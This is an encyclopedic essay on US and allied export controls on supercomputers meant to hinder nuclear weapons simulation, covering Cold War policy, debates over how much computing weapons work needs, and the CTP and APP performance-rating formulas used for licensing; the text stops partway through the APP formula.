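# Export Controls on Supercomputers to Hinder Nuclear Weapons Simulation

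## Why governments restricted computers to hinder nuclear weapons work

Export controls on supercomputers require a seller to get government permission before sending a powerful computer abroad. The United States has applied them since the Cold War, partly together with allies that made such machines or might soon make them. One of their main purposes was to make it harder for other countries to use computer simulations in place of nuclear tests when designing nuclear weapons or keeping old ones reliable. US documents of the 1990s usually call the machines high-performance computers, or HPCs; "supercomputer" is the older term. The policy grew out of the general Western embargo on the Soviet bloc, and in 1984 the United States and Japan made a separate agreement on supercomputers. The most similar controls today are the US restrictions on chips for artificial intelligence.

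### Simulation in place of test explosions

A weapons simulation is a program that calculates how an explosion develops. It divides the weapon into a grid of cells and stores a few numbers for each one, such as density, temperature and pressure. It then uses the laws of physics to update those numbers in thousands of time steps, each covering a tiny fraction of a second. A designer can then see, for instance, how much energy the weapon released. A finer grid makes the simulation more accurate but requires much more computation. Halving the width of the cells in three dimensions produces eight times as many of them, and the time steps usually have to halve as well, so the work grows about sixteenfold.

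Designers cannot rely on equations alone, because materials in an exploding weapon reach pressures and temperatures that are hard to reproduce in a laboratory, and the programs approximate whatever nobody can compute directly. Designers therefore run a program on a weapon they have already exploded, compare its output with the measurements, and correct the program until the two agree. If a program matches a long series of past tests, designers can place some trust in its results for a slightly different design or a warhead whose materials have aged, but they have much less reason to trust a program without that record.

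McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a study for the US Congress, point out that simulating a nuclear test takes data from real tests as well as computing power. Few countries have tested nuclear weapons, and those that have guard their data closely. A country with such data can use better computers to reduce the number of tests it needs, perhaps to none. This can also hide its progress, since there is no explosion for anyone else to detect.

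By this reasoning, the case for denying computers is strongest against established nuclear powers such as Russia and China, and weaker against a country trying to build its first bomb. Much of the public argument instead stressed the danger from countries without nuclear weapons. Senator John Glenn warned in 1989 that a country could acquire a nuclear arsenal without ever exploding a device. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston 1998) names Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea as the kind of government Glenn had in mind. None of the four had its own test data at the time.

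The halt in testing made computing more valuable to the laboratories that already had test data. The United States stopped explosive testing in 1992. In 1996 it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, as did Russia and China; the treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions but has not entered into force. The Department of Energy, which runs the US weapons laboratories, still had to vouch that the existing weapons would work. According to Johnston, the department's Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative was to supply the simulations for maintaining the arsenal under the treaty. Because the United States was replacing its own tests with computers, it had an obvious reason to worry about similar computers in Russian or Chinese laboratories.

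### Dual-use goods and export licences

Supercomputers are dual-use goods, with both civil and military uses. *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994) lists weapons design alongside weather analysis, car-crash simulation, seismic prospecting and drug design. One of the paper's Russian authors headed computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, a nuclear weapons centre. The first Cray-1s, the best-known early supercomputers, also went to both military and civil users. According to NCAR's *CRI Cray-1A S/N 3*, the first machine went to the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1976 for a six-month trial. The first official customer was NCAR, an atmospheric research centre, which paid $8.86 million for its system.

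A total export ban would have cost supercomputer makers their sales to foreign weather services and car companies. Governments instead decide case by case, through export licences. The exporter tells the government who will operate the machine (the end user) and for what purpose (the end use), and officials approve the sale, refuse it, or attach conditions.

In the United States, the Commerce Department has the main responsibility for dual-use goods and the State Department regulates arms shipments, but other departments can intervene. Under a 1997 law, computers above a set speed needed a licence for export to certain countries if Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected. The Subgroup on Nuclear Export Controls reviewed sales with a possible nuclear use. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*, experts from five agencies on this panel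 voted down a Cray sale in October 1995 because nobody could verify how a secret Israeli site would use the computer, though Israel eventually got it.

These departments had conflicting goals. Commerce was supposed to both promote American exports and police them. According to Johnston, the Defense Department delayed or weakened several attempts to loosen the rules in the late 1980s. Much of the later history of the controls is a dispute over whether trade or hindering weapons work should take priority.

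### From the Cold War embargo to the agreements with Japan

Wallerstein and Snyder's *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* traces the reasoning behind the embargo to NATO's reliance on better weapons, since its members could not match the Soviet bloc in troops and tanks. A lead in technology is useful only while the other side lacks the technology, so this choice committed the alliance to denying it. Congress had already passed a peacetime Export Control Act in 1949, the same year the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, in Paris.

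CoCom's members kept common lists of restricted goods, and the committee could block a sale that a member wanted to make, although it was not based on a treaty. According to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, the United States was the only one of the 17 members that also controlled buyers' resale of the goods to third countries.

Export control lists included computers from early on. Until the mid-1980s, nearly every computer bound for a communist country needed explicit approval, according to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study sponsored by the Commerce and Defense Departments. Approval depended on politics. The Ford administration let Control Data, an American maker of large computers, sell machines to the Soviet oil and gas industries, but Carter and Reagan cancelled sales over Soviet human rights policy and the invasion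 of Afghanistan.

A Nixon-era directive, preserved in the CIA's *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976), limited sales of larger computers to "demonstrably peaceful applications". But in October 1976 the White House approved a Control Data sale to China that did not meet the directive's safeguards, in part because the Secretary of State thought it served American foreign policy.

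The United States had earlier considered blocking computer sales to an ally for specifically nuclear reasons. France had tested its first bomb in 1960 and was building a nuclear force outside NATO's control. Under the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964), the United States opposed new national nuclear forces unless their owners assigned them to NATO. That same year, it had to decide on two computer sales to France. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President’s Special Assistant*, Dean Rusk thought the issue was largely whether blocking the sales would inhibit the French nuclear programme enough to justify interfering with trade.

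American officials later also gave the French a legal reason for the restrictions. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere forbids its members to encourage such tests, and a computer for weapons design might count as encouragement. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt reviewed the policy in 1975 in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* and saw little basis for that reading of the treaty.

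By then France wanted a CDC-7600, one of Control Data's most powerful machines, for its weapons designers. In 1976 Henry Kissinger recommended the sale in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*. He expected a refusal would either deprive the French of an important machine or push them to improvise by combining several less advanced American computers they already owned. It would not prevent them from developing their forces, "though it may slow that process somewhat". The modest delay and the improvised substitute both came up again in the 1990s in arguments about other countries.

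Johnston dates the entry of supercomputers into the export debate to the mid-1970s, when Cray Research released its first products, but the French cases show that the question was at least ten years older. Cray's machines created a small class of computers that officials could single out. They were large, few in number and dependent on long-term support from their maker, so Johnston thinks a country would have had trouble acquiring and running one in secret.

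Japanese companies learned to build supercomputers in the early 1980s, making Japan a second supplier. A buyer refused by the United States would now buy from Japan instead. The American and Japanese governments reached an arrangement in 1984, known as the Supercomputer Control Regime. McLoughlin and Fergusson call it the first multilateral attempt to control supercomputer exports explicitly for non-proliferation (stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction). Unlike CoCom, which dealt with the communist bloc, the new arrangement also covered buyers outside it.

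For seven years the arrangement relied on an unpublished list. According to Goodman and colleagues, the United States and Japan coordinated exports of the ten or so fastest computers, identified by name, and new models came under the controls once they passed a set speed. The United States had no written regulations, so the Commerce Department informally told the few manufacturers what safeguards a particular sale required, such as software to audit usage records or 24-hour surveillance of the machine. The manufacturers came to see the decisions as arbitrary and suspected that Japan was more lenient with its own companies. In 1988 Congress required the Commerce Department to publish a definition of a supercomputer.

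Between March and June 1991 the two governments replaced the list of names with a performance figure, 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second, the US unit for rating computers). Each could now spend 30 days reviewing the other's licence applications. Both governments required strict safeguards for sales to countries of concern, such as those that had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and relaxed the procedure for sales to Western allies. The White House announced the revision on 7 June 1991, the day after the talks ended, although McLoughlin and Fergusson date it to 1990. In the announcement, *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls*, Marlin Fitzwater (1991) said that both countries considered supercomputers a strategic concern, "particularly for the development of nuclear weapons and missiles".

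### Codebreaking, submarines and other reasons

Governments always had reasons besides nuclear weapons to restrict supercomputer exports. In *Message to the Congress Reporting on the National Emergency*, President Bush (1992) named cryptology, strategic defence and submarine warfare as the interests at stake. Speed matters in these fields because a late answer may be useless. A codebreaker may need a key within a day, and a navy tracking a submarine needs its result in minutes or seconds.

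Conventional weapons were another, growing reason for the restrictions. Goodman and colleagues found that by 1995 the American military routinely used supercomputers to design things such as stealth aircraft and armour-piercing projectiles, and that nuclear work was no longer the most demanding use.

Washington also used the controls as a penalty. In June 1991 it limited computer sales to China because Chinese organisations had transferred missile technology to other countries (Fitzwater, 1991, *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Constraints on Trade With China*). It decided to lift the restriction the following February, after China promised to follow the international guidelines on missile exports. Such a measure could succeed as diplomacy even if it made no difference to weapons designers. The evidence about nuclear weapons therefore relates to only part of the controls' purpose,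 though officials put that part first in 1991.

### Three premises

By the mid-1990s the Soviet Union had gone and ordinary computers were catching up with the old supercomputers. Goodman and colleagues asked what would have to be true for the policy still to make sense. They identified three premises:

1. Some problems of great importance to national security require high-performance computers. Without them the problems are insoluble, or soluble only in a severely degraded form.
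2. Some countries of concern have the scientific and military means to work on these problems.
3. The computers have features that make effective control possible.

The policy has no justification unless the first two both hold, and even a well-justified policy may not work if the third fails.

The first premise assumes that speed is the most important thing about a computer and that a single number can measure it. The second concerns everything a country needs besides the computer. Goodman and colleagues give the example of a country that can design an advanced fighter on a supercomputer but lacks the factories to build one. A country seeking nuclear weapons might similarly lack plutonium or enriched uranium or, for more refined designs, test data. The third premise assumes that countries of concern have no supplier outside the countries that apply the controls.

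Goodman and colleagues thought there was a strong case that all three premises held during the Cold War, and they knew of few successful covert acquisitions of Western supercomputers. Galeev and Sastry are more critical of CoCom's enforcement. They write that the Soviet Union became expert at smuggling and copying Western computers, and that the smuggled machines included a few supercomputers. The two accounts differ partly in scope, since CoCom's controls on a long list of industrial goods were bound to leak more than a control on ten very large machines. But the disagreement leaves some doubt about how well the third premise held, even in its best years.

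The Stanford assessment in 1995 was that the premises still held in the short term, though less firmly than before, and that the controls would weaken considerably over the longer term. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (1995), issued that October, Clinton said that controls should concentrate on exports that had significant national security uses and were not already too widely available to control. His position was close to the first and third premises. The following sections test all three premises against the record, beginning with whether nuclear weapons work needed computers of this kind.

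## How much computing nuclear weapons work needs

The first premise is that some important security problems are impossible or nearly impossible to solve without high-performance computers. Nuclear weapons had long been a standard example. But when the US government relaxed its computer controls in January 1996, it had not assessed what particular countries could do with the machines.

In December 1997 the House Committee on National Security told the Energy and Defense Departments to study sales of computers rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to tier 3, a group of about 50 countries under stricter controls. The Energy Department finished its study, on nuclear weapons, in June 1998. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, includes the study's main findings. A House select committee chaired by Christopher Cox also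 relied on the department's judgments in its 1999 report on China's acquisition of American technology.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a companion report with the same main title, covers the decision to revise the rules. GAO found that scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had already collected information on how countries of concern could use fast computers for nuclear weapons. The Commerce Department told GAO that this information had played no part in the decision.

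### The Energy Department's 1998 study

According to GAO, the department concluded that the effect of a faster computer depends on how complex the weapon is and, even more, on whether the country has good test data relevant to that weapon, so its findings differed by country. The table lists these findings alongside commonly published counts of nuclear tests.

| Country | Nuclear tests by June 1998 | What faster computers would add |
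|---|---|---|
| A country starting a nuclear programme | None | Little. It could probably make only rudimentary weapons, and personal computers are adequate for those |
| India and Pakistan | A few, nearly all in May 1998 | Better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, because both countries now had more test data |
| China | About 45 | More than for any other country, particularly under a test ban |
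| Russia | More than 700, as the Soviet Union | Less than for China, but some added confidence in existing weapons |

Faster computers most help a country that has conducted a moderate number of nuclear tests. A country that has never tested lacks the data to benefit much from a faster computer. Russia had tested so often that extra computing would add relatively little. China was in between, with enough data to make simulation worthwhile but too little to manage comfortably without it.

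The amount of computing a country needs for nuclear weapons work can change quickly, as it did for India and Pakistan. Both exploded devices underground weeks before the department finished its study. The computers on the market were the same in June as in April, but the tests enabled both countries to do more with them. An export rule based only on computer speed would not account for this change.

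The department was judging what these countries could do with faster computers, not documenting what they had done. When GAO asked the Defense Department and other agencies how specific countries would use the machines for missiles or for chemical, biological and conventional weapons, officials had no information. The Defense Department still had not finished its own study in September 1998.

### Test data and the size of the change

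The Cox Committee explained more fully why the requirement varies so much. A small change to a well-tested weapon needs only a modest calculation, since the program stays close to what past tests measured. An aged or new warhead differs more from what was tested, so the program has to represent more of the physics directly, which takes more computing.

The committee sorted the cases by how much test data a country has. A country at one end of the range has tested both new and aged weapons. The next has conducted between one and six tests for each class of warhead. A country at the other end has conducted only a few tests of a design, or none since its components reached ten years old. The committee placed China's needs somewhere within this broad range but admitted that it did not know where.

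A two-dimensional model may be enough for less extensive changes to a weapon, and the committee considered machines of 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS useful for that work, though it said their precise value was unclear. To make major changes, develop new warheads or study the effects of ageing without test explosions, it thought a country needed complete three-dimensional models and a computer of at least one million MTOPS.

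The two figures differ by a factor of 100 to 500, probably because a three-dimensional grid has so many more cells. As an illustration, using grid sizes that do not come from the committee, a two-dimensional grid with 300 cells along each side has 90,000 cells, while a three-dimensional grid with the same spacing has 27 million, or 300 times as many. A two-dimensional model leaves out variation in the third direction, but a real explosion happens in three dimensions. The committee noted that some uncertainty therefore always remains in two-dimensional results, however fast the computer.

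The committee based its million-MTOPS figure for China on the US programme for maintaining weapons without testing, which was finding that it needed machines in the range of millions of MTOPS to model ageing in three dimensions. But China might have managed with less computing power. The committee wrote that the value of fast computers to China depended partly on how much uncertainty its government would accept. Goodman and colleagues had similarly argued in 1995 that other countries could keep their weapons dependable by simpler measures that needed far less computing.

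The committee's estimate of one million MTOPS for full three-dimensional work was also far above anything the United States was selling. The most powerful American computers exported to China by then were two machines of about 10,000 MTOPS, one hundredth of the estimate, both exported in 1998. The licensing dispute of the 1990s, over machines of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS, was therefore about two-dimensional modelling and other lesser uses. The estimate mattered more as a warning about later sales.

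The work does not suddenly become possible at either figure. If a calculation takes one day on a computer of a million MTOPS, a computer of 10,000 MTOPS with enough memory could in principle finish it in 100 days. Designers could also use a coarser grid and accept a rougher answer. The committee acknowledged that many programs run on less capable machines, with less detail and longer waits.

A minimum requirement is difficult to establish even by asking the users. Goodman and colleagues tried this with American defence projects, mostly outside the nuclear field. They asked engineers for the least computing power needed to run their programs, and the answers were often subjective. Most scientists and engineers consider their current computer barely adequate, and when they get a faster one they soon use it for a more detailed problem. Most of the data that was easy to obtain showed how much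 computing power projects used or hoped to use, not the least they could have managed with.

Test data can partly replace computing power. The Cox Committee judged that China would need much less computing if it had stolen American test data. But a faster computer cannot supply missing measurements. Even the United States, with the largest collection of test results in the world, planned to check its new programs against those results. *ASCI and National Security* (1998), in the Livermore weapons laboratory's magazine *Science & Technology Review*, listed this validation among the main challenges for the programs' developers.

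### The case that computing was secondary

Sceptics of the controls pointed to the computers that existing nuclear powers had used. In *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on science until 1995, likewise concluded that high-performance computers had never been essential even for designing fairly sophisticated nuclear weapons. The United States had developed highly advanced weapons with machines vastly slower than those of 1994. OTA's reference point was the Cray X-MP, an American supercomputer of the early 1980s with a peak speed of about 235 MTOPS. By March 1994 the government no longer required individual licences to send computers four times as fast as the X-MP to most of its former Cold War adversaries.

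The Soviet Union and China had developed their weapons with even less computing power than the United States. OTA's source for this was *Some Myths About High-Performance Computers*, a 1990 paper on nuclear weapons design by the consultant Jack Worlton. This history counts against the myth that a country must have a supercomputer to have a serious arsenal. If three countries had built thermonuclear weapons without modern machines, denying those machines to a fourth would not reliably stop it.

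Goodman and colleagues agreed that nuclear weapons work had never needed enormous computing power, despite the "common knowledge" that it did. They estimated that designing first-generation weapons took less than 1,500 MTOPS, and noted that the designers of the very first ones had only mechanical calculators. For more advanced weapons, they thought a country needed at least 1,500 MTOPS and tests of its own. They doubted that any computer then available would be enough without test data.

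Given these figures, the controls could have only a limited effect. According to the same study, governments could no longer control computers below about 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. A country with test data could therefore do useful work on machines it could probably get despite the controls, and even the fastest machine on the market could not make up for a lack of test data. The controls could matter mainly for countries that had already tested and wanted to avoid further tests, because they could use computers well above 5,000 MTOPS.

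In *Testimony of William A. Reinsch* (1998), the Commerce Department's under secretary for export administration told a Senate subcommittee that computers were "not a choke point for military production", meaning an input that a country cannot do without and cannot easily replace. Reinsch said that beyond a few hundred MTOPS, more computing power made no significant difference to designing and manufacturing modern weapons. Many 1998 workstations had more computing power than the United States had used to develop all the bombs in its current arsenal. He thought software skill, manufacturing techniques, experience and good test data were much more important.

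Reinsch also pointed out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries coordinate their nuclear controls, did not consider computers important enough to control. OTA reported that the United States had tried and failed to persuade the group's other members to list supercomputers. Those governments may have had commercial as well as technical reasons for disagreeing.

According to Reinsch, manufacturers had already sold thousands of computers rated between 1,000 and 5,000 MTOPS, which covers the whole range that the Energy Department thought India and Pakistan could now make better use of. So even where the department had identified a real benefit, a licence requirement was unlikely to keep the two countries from getting the computers.

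Commerce made the choke-point argument in written comments on GAO's report, but GAO's auditors were not persuaded. When they asked for the research behind it, the department cited only the 1995 Stanford study. The auditors also found that the argument conflicted with the Defense Department's list of critical technologies, where high-performance computing was described as important for developing weapons of mass destruction. They noted that no US law or regulation made "choke point" the test for controlling an export.

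The legal argument has some force. A 1978 law on nuclear exports requires the Commerce Department to control items that could be "of significance for nuclear explosive purposes" if a buyer misused them. As OTA observed, the law does not define significance, but the word plainly covers more than indispensable items. The Defense Department's list is weaker evidence against Reinsch. Much of what GAO quoted from Defense concerned how computing benefited American forces, which had the money, software and test data to exploit it. This does not show that a country without those resources would gain as much.

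The designers of the existing arsenals could explode a device whenever they wanted to check a calculation, and the United States did so more than a thousand times. Their slow computers were sufficient partly because the tests made up for errors in the programs. A country that has stopped testing cannot do this, so the machines of the 1960s or 1980s are a poor guide to what it needs now. Worlton's historical argument is convincing about acquiring weapons, but it applies much less to maintaining or changing them under a test ban, the situation the Energy Department considered most important for China.

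Some older evidence suggests that computing can replace experiments. In a 1986 report quoted by OTA, the Energy Department said that a 1955 weapon had required 180 tests involving high explosives, while a 1980s weapon needed fewer than five, and it credited computation with the reduction. These figures deserve some caution because the department was making the case for its own supercomputers. They also do not separate the effect of computing from that of the three decades of experience its designers had gained.

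### Delay and doubt instead of prevention

Supporters of the controls could argue that a country without fast computers would work more slowly and trust its results less, even if computers were not indispensable. Goodman and colleagues accepted this argument, though they rejected the common belief about computing power. They expected controls to do little to keep new countries from getting nuclear weapons, but to impede improvements by countries that already had them. Those countries would be less able to run simulations in place of tests, and so would have less confidence in the weapons they kept.

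A government that cannot get the computers it wants has several choices, all with drawbacks. It can keep an older design that it has already tested, even if that design is heavier or less suited to a new missile. It can wait for slower calculations, or accept more doubt about whether a weapon will work. It can also resume testing, which other countries are likely to detect. Export controls can be worthwhile if they push a government towards any of these choices, although none of them stops its weapons programme.

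In *Between a Rock and a Hard-Drive* (1996), John Arquilla, who taught at the US Naval Postgraduate School, took much the same view of the 1995 decision to relax the rules. He expected the change to add few new nuclear states, but thought it might let existing ones increase production and refine their weapons considerably without anyone noticing. He quoted Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project, a group that campaigns for tighter export controls, who warned that Russia and China could now develop their arsenals without underground tests and that the United States would not be able to monitor the work.

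Arquilla also compared the computer controls with Britain's export controls on steam engines in the mid-nineteenth century, when Britain was competing with France at sea. By his account, the British controls raised France's costs by more than 35 percent. But they also gave France a reason to stop depending on Britain, and it built its own steam-engine industry, which it regarded as essential to a great power. Arquilla thought tight computer controls could likewise bring a short-term gain but a long-term loss.

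The argument that export controls delay nuclear weapons work is more plausible than the claim that computers are indispensable to it, but harder to test. Outsiders can eventually see when a control has failed to prevent a weapon. To tell whether it caused delay or doubt, they have to know how quickly the work would have gone without it and how confident the designers would have been. Neither GAO's summary of the Energy Department's findings nor the Stanford study's conclusions on nuclear weapons give the length of the delay in months or years. A five-year delay might justify a large loss of trade, but a delay of a few months probably would not.

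In April 1998 the Stanford group returned to the subject in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. The group found many security uses for fast computers but had increasing difficulty finding any that strongly met all three premises. It concluded that controls on computer hardware were still viable but much weaker than in the past.

### One million MTOPS on current hardware

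The Cox Committee's figure is easier to judge in modern units. A million MTOPS is a million times a million theoretical operations per second:

1,000,000 × 1,000,000 = 1,000,000,000,000 operations per second

Scientists usually measure computing speed in floating-point operations, or flops, per second. These are calculations on numbers with a fractional part, and a trillion of them per second is a teraflop. The MTOPS formula gives full weight to operations on 64-bit numbers, the usual precision for scientific simulation, so one million MTOPS is roughly one teraflop at 64-bit precision.

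Nvidia lists a peak speed of 34 teraflops in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic for the H100, a processor it introduced in 2022 for AI and scientific computing. A single H100 is roughly 145,000 times as fast as the Cray X-MP and, by this conversion, has about 34 times the speed that the committee associated with full three-dimensional modelling.

A chip's speed on AI work is a poor guide to its 64-bit speed. AI programs mostly use much shorter numbers, and some newer chips give up 64-bit speed to handle those faster. Nvidia's B300, a later and more powerful AI processor than the H100, runs at only a little over one teraflop at 64 bits, about one twenty-fifth of the H100's speed. That would still just reach the committee's figure.

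The comparison also uses theoretical peak speeds. GAO noted that an MTOPS rating indicates a computer's raw speed, not how it will perform on a particular task. A simulation may spend much of its time moving data instead of calculating, and may need more memory than one processor has. The committee was describing a complete computer, with memory and connections to match its speed, so a single chip with the same peak speed is not necessarily a substitute, though a small group of such chips might be.

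One million MTOPS was also a minimum, and American weapons laboratories have gone far past it. El Capitan, which Livermore now uses for nuclear weapons work, has exceeded 1.7 exaflops on a standard 64-bit test, or about 1.7 million times the committee's figure. The laboratories clearly find such speed useful, but another country may not need it to maintain a smaller arsenal. A country that bought an equally fast machine would still lack the data from the thousand or so American nuclear tests that help El Capitan's users judge whether to trust its results.

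## How a computer's performance was scored for licensing

An exporter must know before a sale whether a computer needs a licence, and officials must be able to check the answer. The simplest rule gives every computer a score and requires a licence above a set figure. *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, lists the requirements for such a score. The calculation must be easy, independent of software and open to government audit, and it must give each computer a single number.

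These requirements favour a theoretical peak, the most arithmetic a computer could do in a second if every part of it were always busy. A manufacturer can usually calculate this from the design alone. Measuring how fast the computer does useful work requires running a program on it, and the result depends partly on the program.

### From named machines to a formula

Until 1991 the United States and Japan could name the few supercomputers they wanted to control, but no list could cover all the smaller computers that also needed licences. One test the United States applied to computer exports was a formula called the processing data rate, or PDR. According to Lawrence's *Issues in Interpreting the Export Administration Regulations' "Processing Data Rate"*, new designs had made the formula hard to apply consistently by the late 1980s. For example, many processors had started to use pipelining,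 which starts one operation before the previous one has finished, and it was unclear how to count the overlapping operations.

The Commerce Department also asked the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, whether timed runs of real programs, known as benchmarks, could replace some of the formulas. The floating-point version of PDR was a likely candidate. It estimated much the same thing as the megaflops (millions of floating-point operations per second) that manufacturers advertised.

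The department ultimately kept using a theoretical measure of performance. In August 1991 it began rating computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

### The CTP formula

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), a revision of the rule, sets out the calculation. It starts with the "computing element", typically the unit in a processor that does arithmetic. The exporter finds how many operations each element can complete in a second, adjusts that rate for the length of the numbers, and then combines the adjusted rates.

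For floating-point arithmetic, the rate R is one divided by the time for an addition or a multiplication, whichever is faster. The time is in microseconds, so R is in millions of operations per second. For whole-number arithmetic, the formula divides the rate by three. An element that can add and multiply in the same cycle counts as two elements.

The formula then multiplies R by a factor L, which depends on the word length, WL, the number of bits in each number:

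L = 1/3 + WL/96

L is 1 for 64-bit numbers, 2/3 for 32-bit numbers and 1/2 for 16-bit numbers. The element's theoretical performance, TP, is R multiplied by L.

To get the score for the whole computer, the exporter ranks the elements from fastest to slowest and adds them up, counting the fastest in full and discounting the rest:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + C₃ × TP₃ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

Each C is a coefficient that reflects how closely its element is connected to the others. *Category 4*, the computer section of the US control list as it stood in October 2001, sets C at a flat 0.75 for elements that share one memory.

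A small server might have four processors that share a memory. Each runs at 200 megahertz, completes one 64-bit floating-point operation per cycle and, for simplicity, does nothing else at the same time.

- A cycle lasts 0.005 microseconds, so R = 1 ÷ 0.005 = 200.
- The numbers are 64 bits long, so L = 1 and TP = 200 × 1 = 200.
- The first processor counts in full and the other three at 0.75, so CTP = 200 + 3 × (0.75 × 200) = 650 MTOPS.

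The score would fall by a third, to about 433 MTOPS, if the processors handled only 32-bit numbers. If the server shipped with one processor and three empty sockets, it would score 200 MTOPS. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) describes this gap, in which the exporter rated the computer as shipped and the buyer could add three uncontrolled processors later.

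The discount was steeper for large machines whose processors each had their own memory. The coefficient was 0.75 up to the 32nd element, 0.60 up to the 64th, 0.45 up to the 256th and 0.30 after that. A machine with 1,024 elements of 100 MTOPS each would score 36,025 MTOPS, about 35 percent of its elements' combined rating.

Slow links could reduce the score further. The formula compared the data rate of an element's connections with a standard of 20 megabytes per second and gave no extra credit above that. The standard was still the same in 2001, when another entry in *Category 4* controlled external links faster than 1.25 gigabytes per second, over 60 times the standard. By then the adjustment was nearly the same for good and mediocre modern connections.

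Gordon Bell, chief scientist at the computer maker Stardent, attacked the formula while it was still a proposal. In his May 1991 magazine column, *If You Like Pointless Exercises*, he complained that no machine could ever deliver its CTP, because the figure had no physical meaning. PDR at least came close to the advertised speed, and an experiment could confirm it. He also objected that a machine doing fast logical operations on 16-bit data could score as high as one doing 64-bit floating-point arithmetic.

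Under the 1994 version, a processor limited to 16-bit whole numbers or simple logic could achieve a high score, but not easily. The formula counted a third of its rate and then halved that, so it had to run six times as fast to match a processor that received full credit. Giving some credit for such work made sense because the controls covered codebreaking, which relies heavily on whole-number and logical operations. But the score mixed several kinds of computing and did not measure any of them well.

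Bell wanted the government to choose one or two benchmarks to suit whatever it was trying to control, such as weapons calculations or decryption. Bell's suggestions included Linpack, which times a computer on a large set of linear equations. A Commerce advisory committee of government and industry members looked at Linpack again in 2000 and found that the result would change with the operating system, so the exporter would have to know which one the buyer meant to use. Some industry representatives told GAO that designers could find ways around any benchmark once it was in the rules.

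### What a theoretical peak leaves out

Memory is often the main reason a computer falls short of its peak speed. Suppose a program adds two long lists of 64-bit numbers. For each addition, the processor has to fetch two eight-byte numbers and store a third, moving 24 bytes in total. A processor capable of 200 million additions a second would need to move 4.8 gigabytes a second to run at its peak. If the memory can handle only a tenth of that, the processor runs at a tenth of its peak, but its CTP is still 200 MTOPS.

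The other three processors in the four-processor server would then not speed up this task, because the first already uses all the data the memory can deliver. The formula would still add 450 MTOPS for them. The four processors might come close to their full speed on programs that do many operations on each number they fetch.

According to the 2006 guide, good software tuning, including an efficient compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions), can double an application's speed on the same hardware. A score based only on hardware cannot reflect this, and an export official could hardly predict how skilled a foreign laboratory's programmers would be.

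In December 1997 the Defense Department brought together officials, manufacturers and academics to judge how well MTOPS still worked. According to GAO, they thought it was adequate for a single computing element, but found that the performance of complete systems could differ from the rating by up to a factor of two. They expected larger differences as designs changed. A factor of two can easily change whether a particular model needs a licence, though it hardly matters for telling a desktop computer from a weapons laboratory's supercomputer.

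By 2000, the government and industry experts GAO consulted agreed that MTOPS was no longer a valid measure. They said it did not properly capture memory access times, the connections between processors, or the speed of the internal wiring that carries data.

The Cox Committee reported that the US weapons laboratories did not rate their own computers in MTOPS, so its million-MTOPS estimate was presumably converted from some other measure, which added to the uncertainty.

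### Vector and massively parallel machines

The weaknesses of a peak figure were most obvious in comparisons between the two main designs of the 1990s. Traditional supercomputers from Cray and Japan's NEC and Fujitsu were vector machines. McLoughlin and Fergusson explain that a scalar processor performs one operation for each instruction, while a vector processor repeats the operation on a whole row of numbers. Vector machines usually had a few very fast processors and expensive memory that could supply them with data quickly.

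A massively parallel machine has hundreds or thousands of relatively cheap processors, often the same kind used in ordinary workstations. Programmers have to divide the problem among them. In a weapons simulation, each processor might take one block of the grid. After every time step it has to exchange values with the processors handling neighbouring blocks, because what happens at the edge of one block affects the next. If the links are slow, the processors spend much of their time waiting for data.

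Some problems do not divide well among processors. If a twentieth of a calculation has to run in sequence, 1,024 processors will finish it only about 20 times as fast as one processor, even with perfect links between them. If the whole calculation can be divided, they could be 1,024 times as fast. Under the CTP formula, a machine with 1,024 processors was rated at about 360 times the performance of one processor, regardless of the problem. This might be a reasonable average, but it could be badly wrong for a particular program.

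A Defense Department official told GAO that traditional machines could still solve some militarily important problems that nobody could divide among clustered computers. Industry experts estimated the market for these traditional machines at about 300 a year. The department was considering a rule based on how quickly data could move between the processor and main memory, which would have distinguished them from ordinary computers more directly than MTOPS did.

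### Adjusted peak performance

In 2005 the United States and Japan proposed a simpler formula to replace the old one. They took it to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of exporting countries that succeeded CoCom, and its members accepted it unanimously. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) brought it into US rules that April. The new score, adjusted peak performance (APP), was measured in weighted teraflops (WT).

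The 2006 guide gives two main reasons for the change. CTP had become difficult to calculate, because exporters sometimes needed confidential design details, and even with them experts disagreed about the right value. CTP also greatly overstated the performance of systems built from ordinary scalar processors, compared with true vector supercomputers.

APP counts only additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more. The exporter finds each processor's peak rate R in teraflops, multiplies it by a weight W, and adds up the results:

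APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

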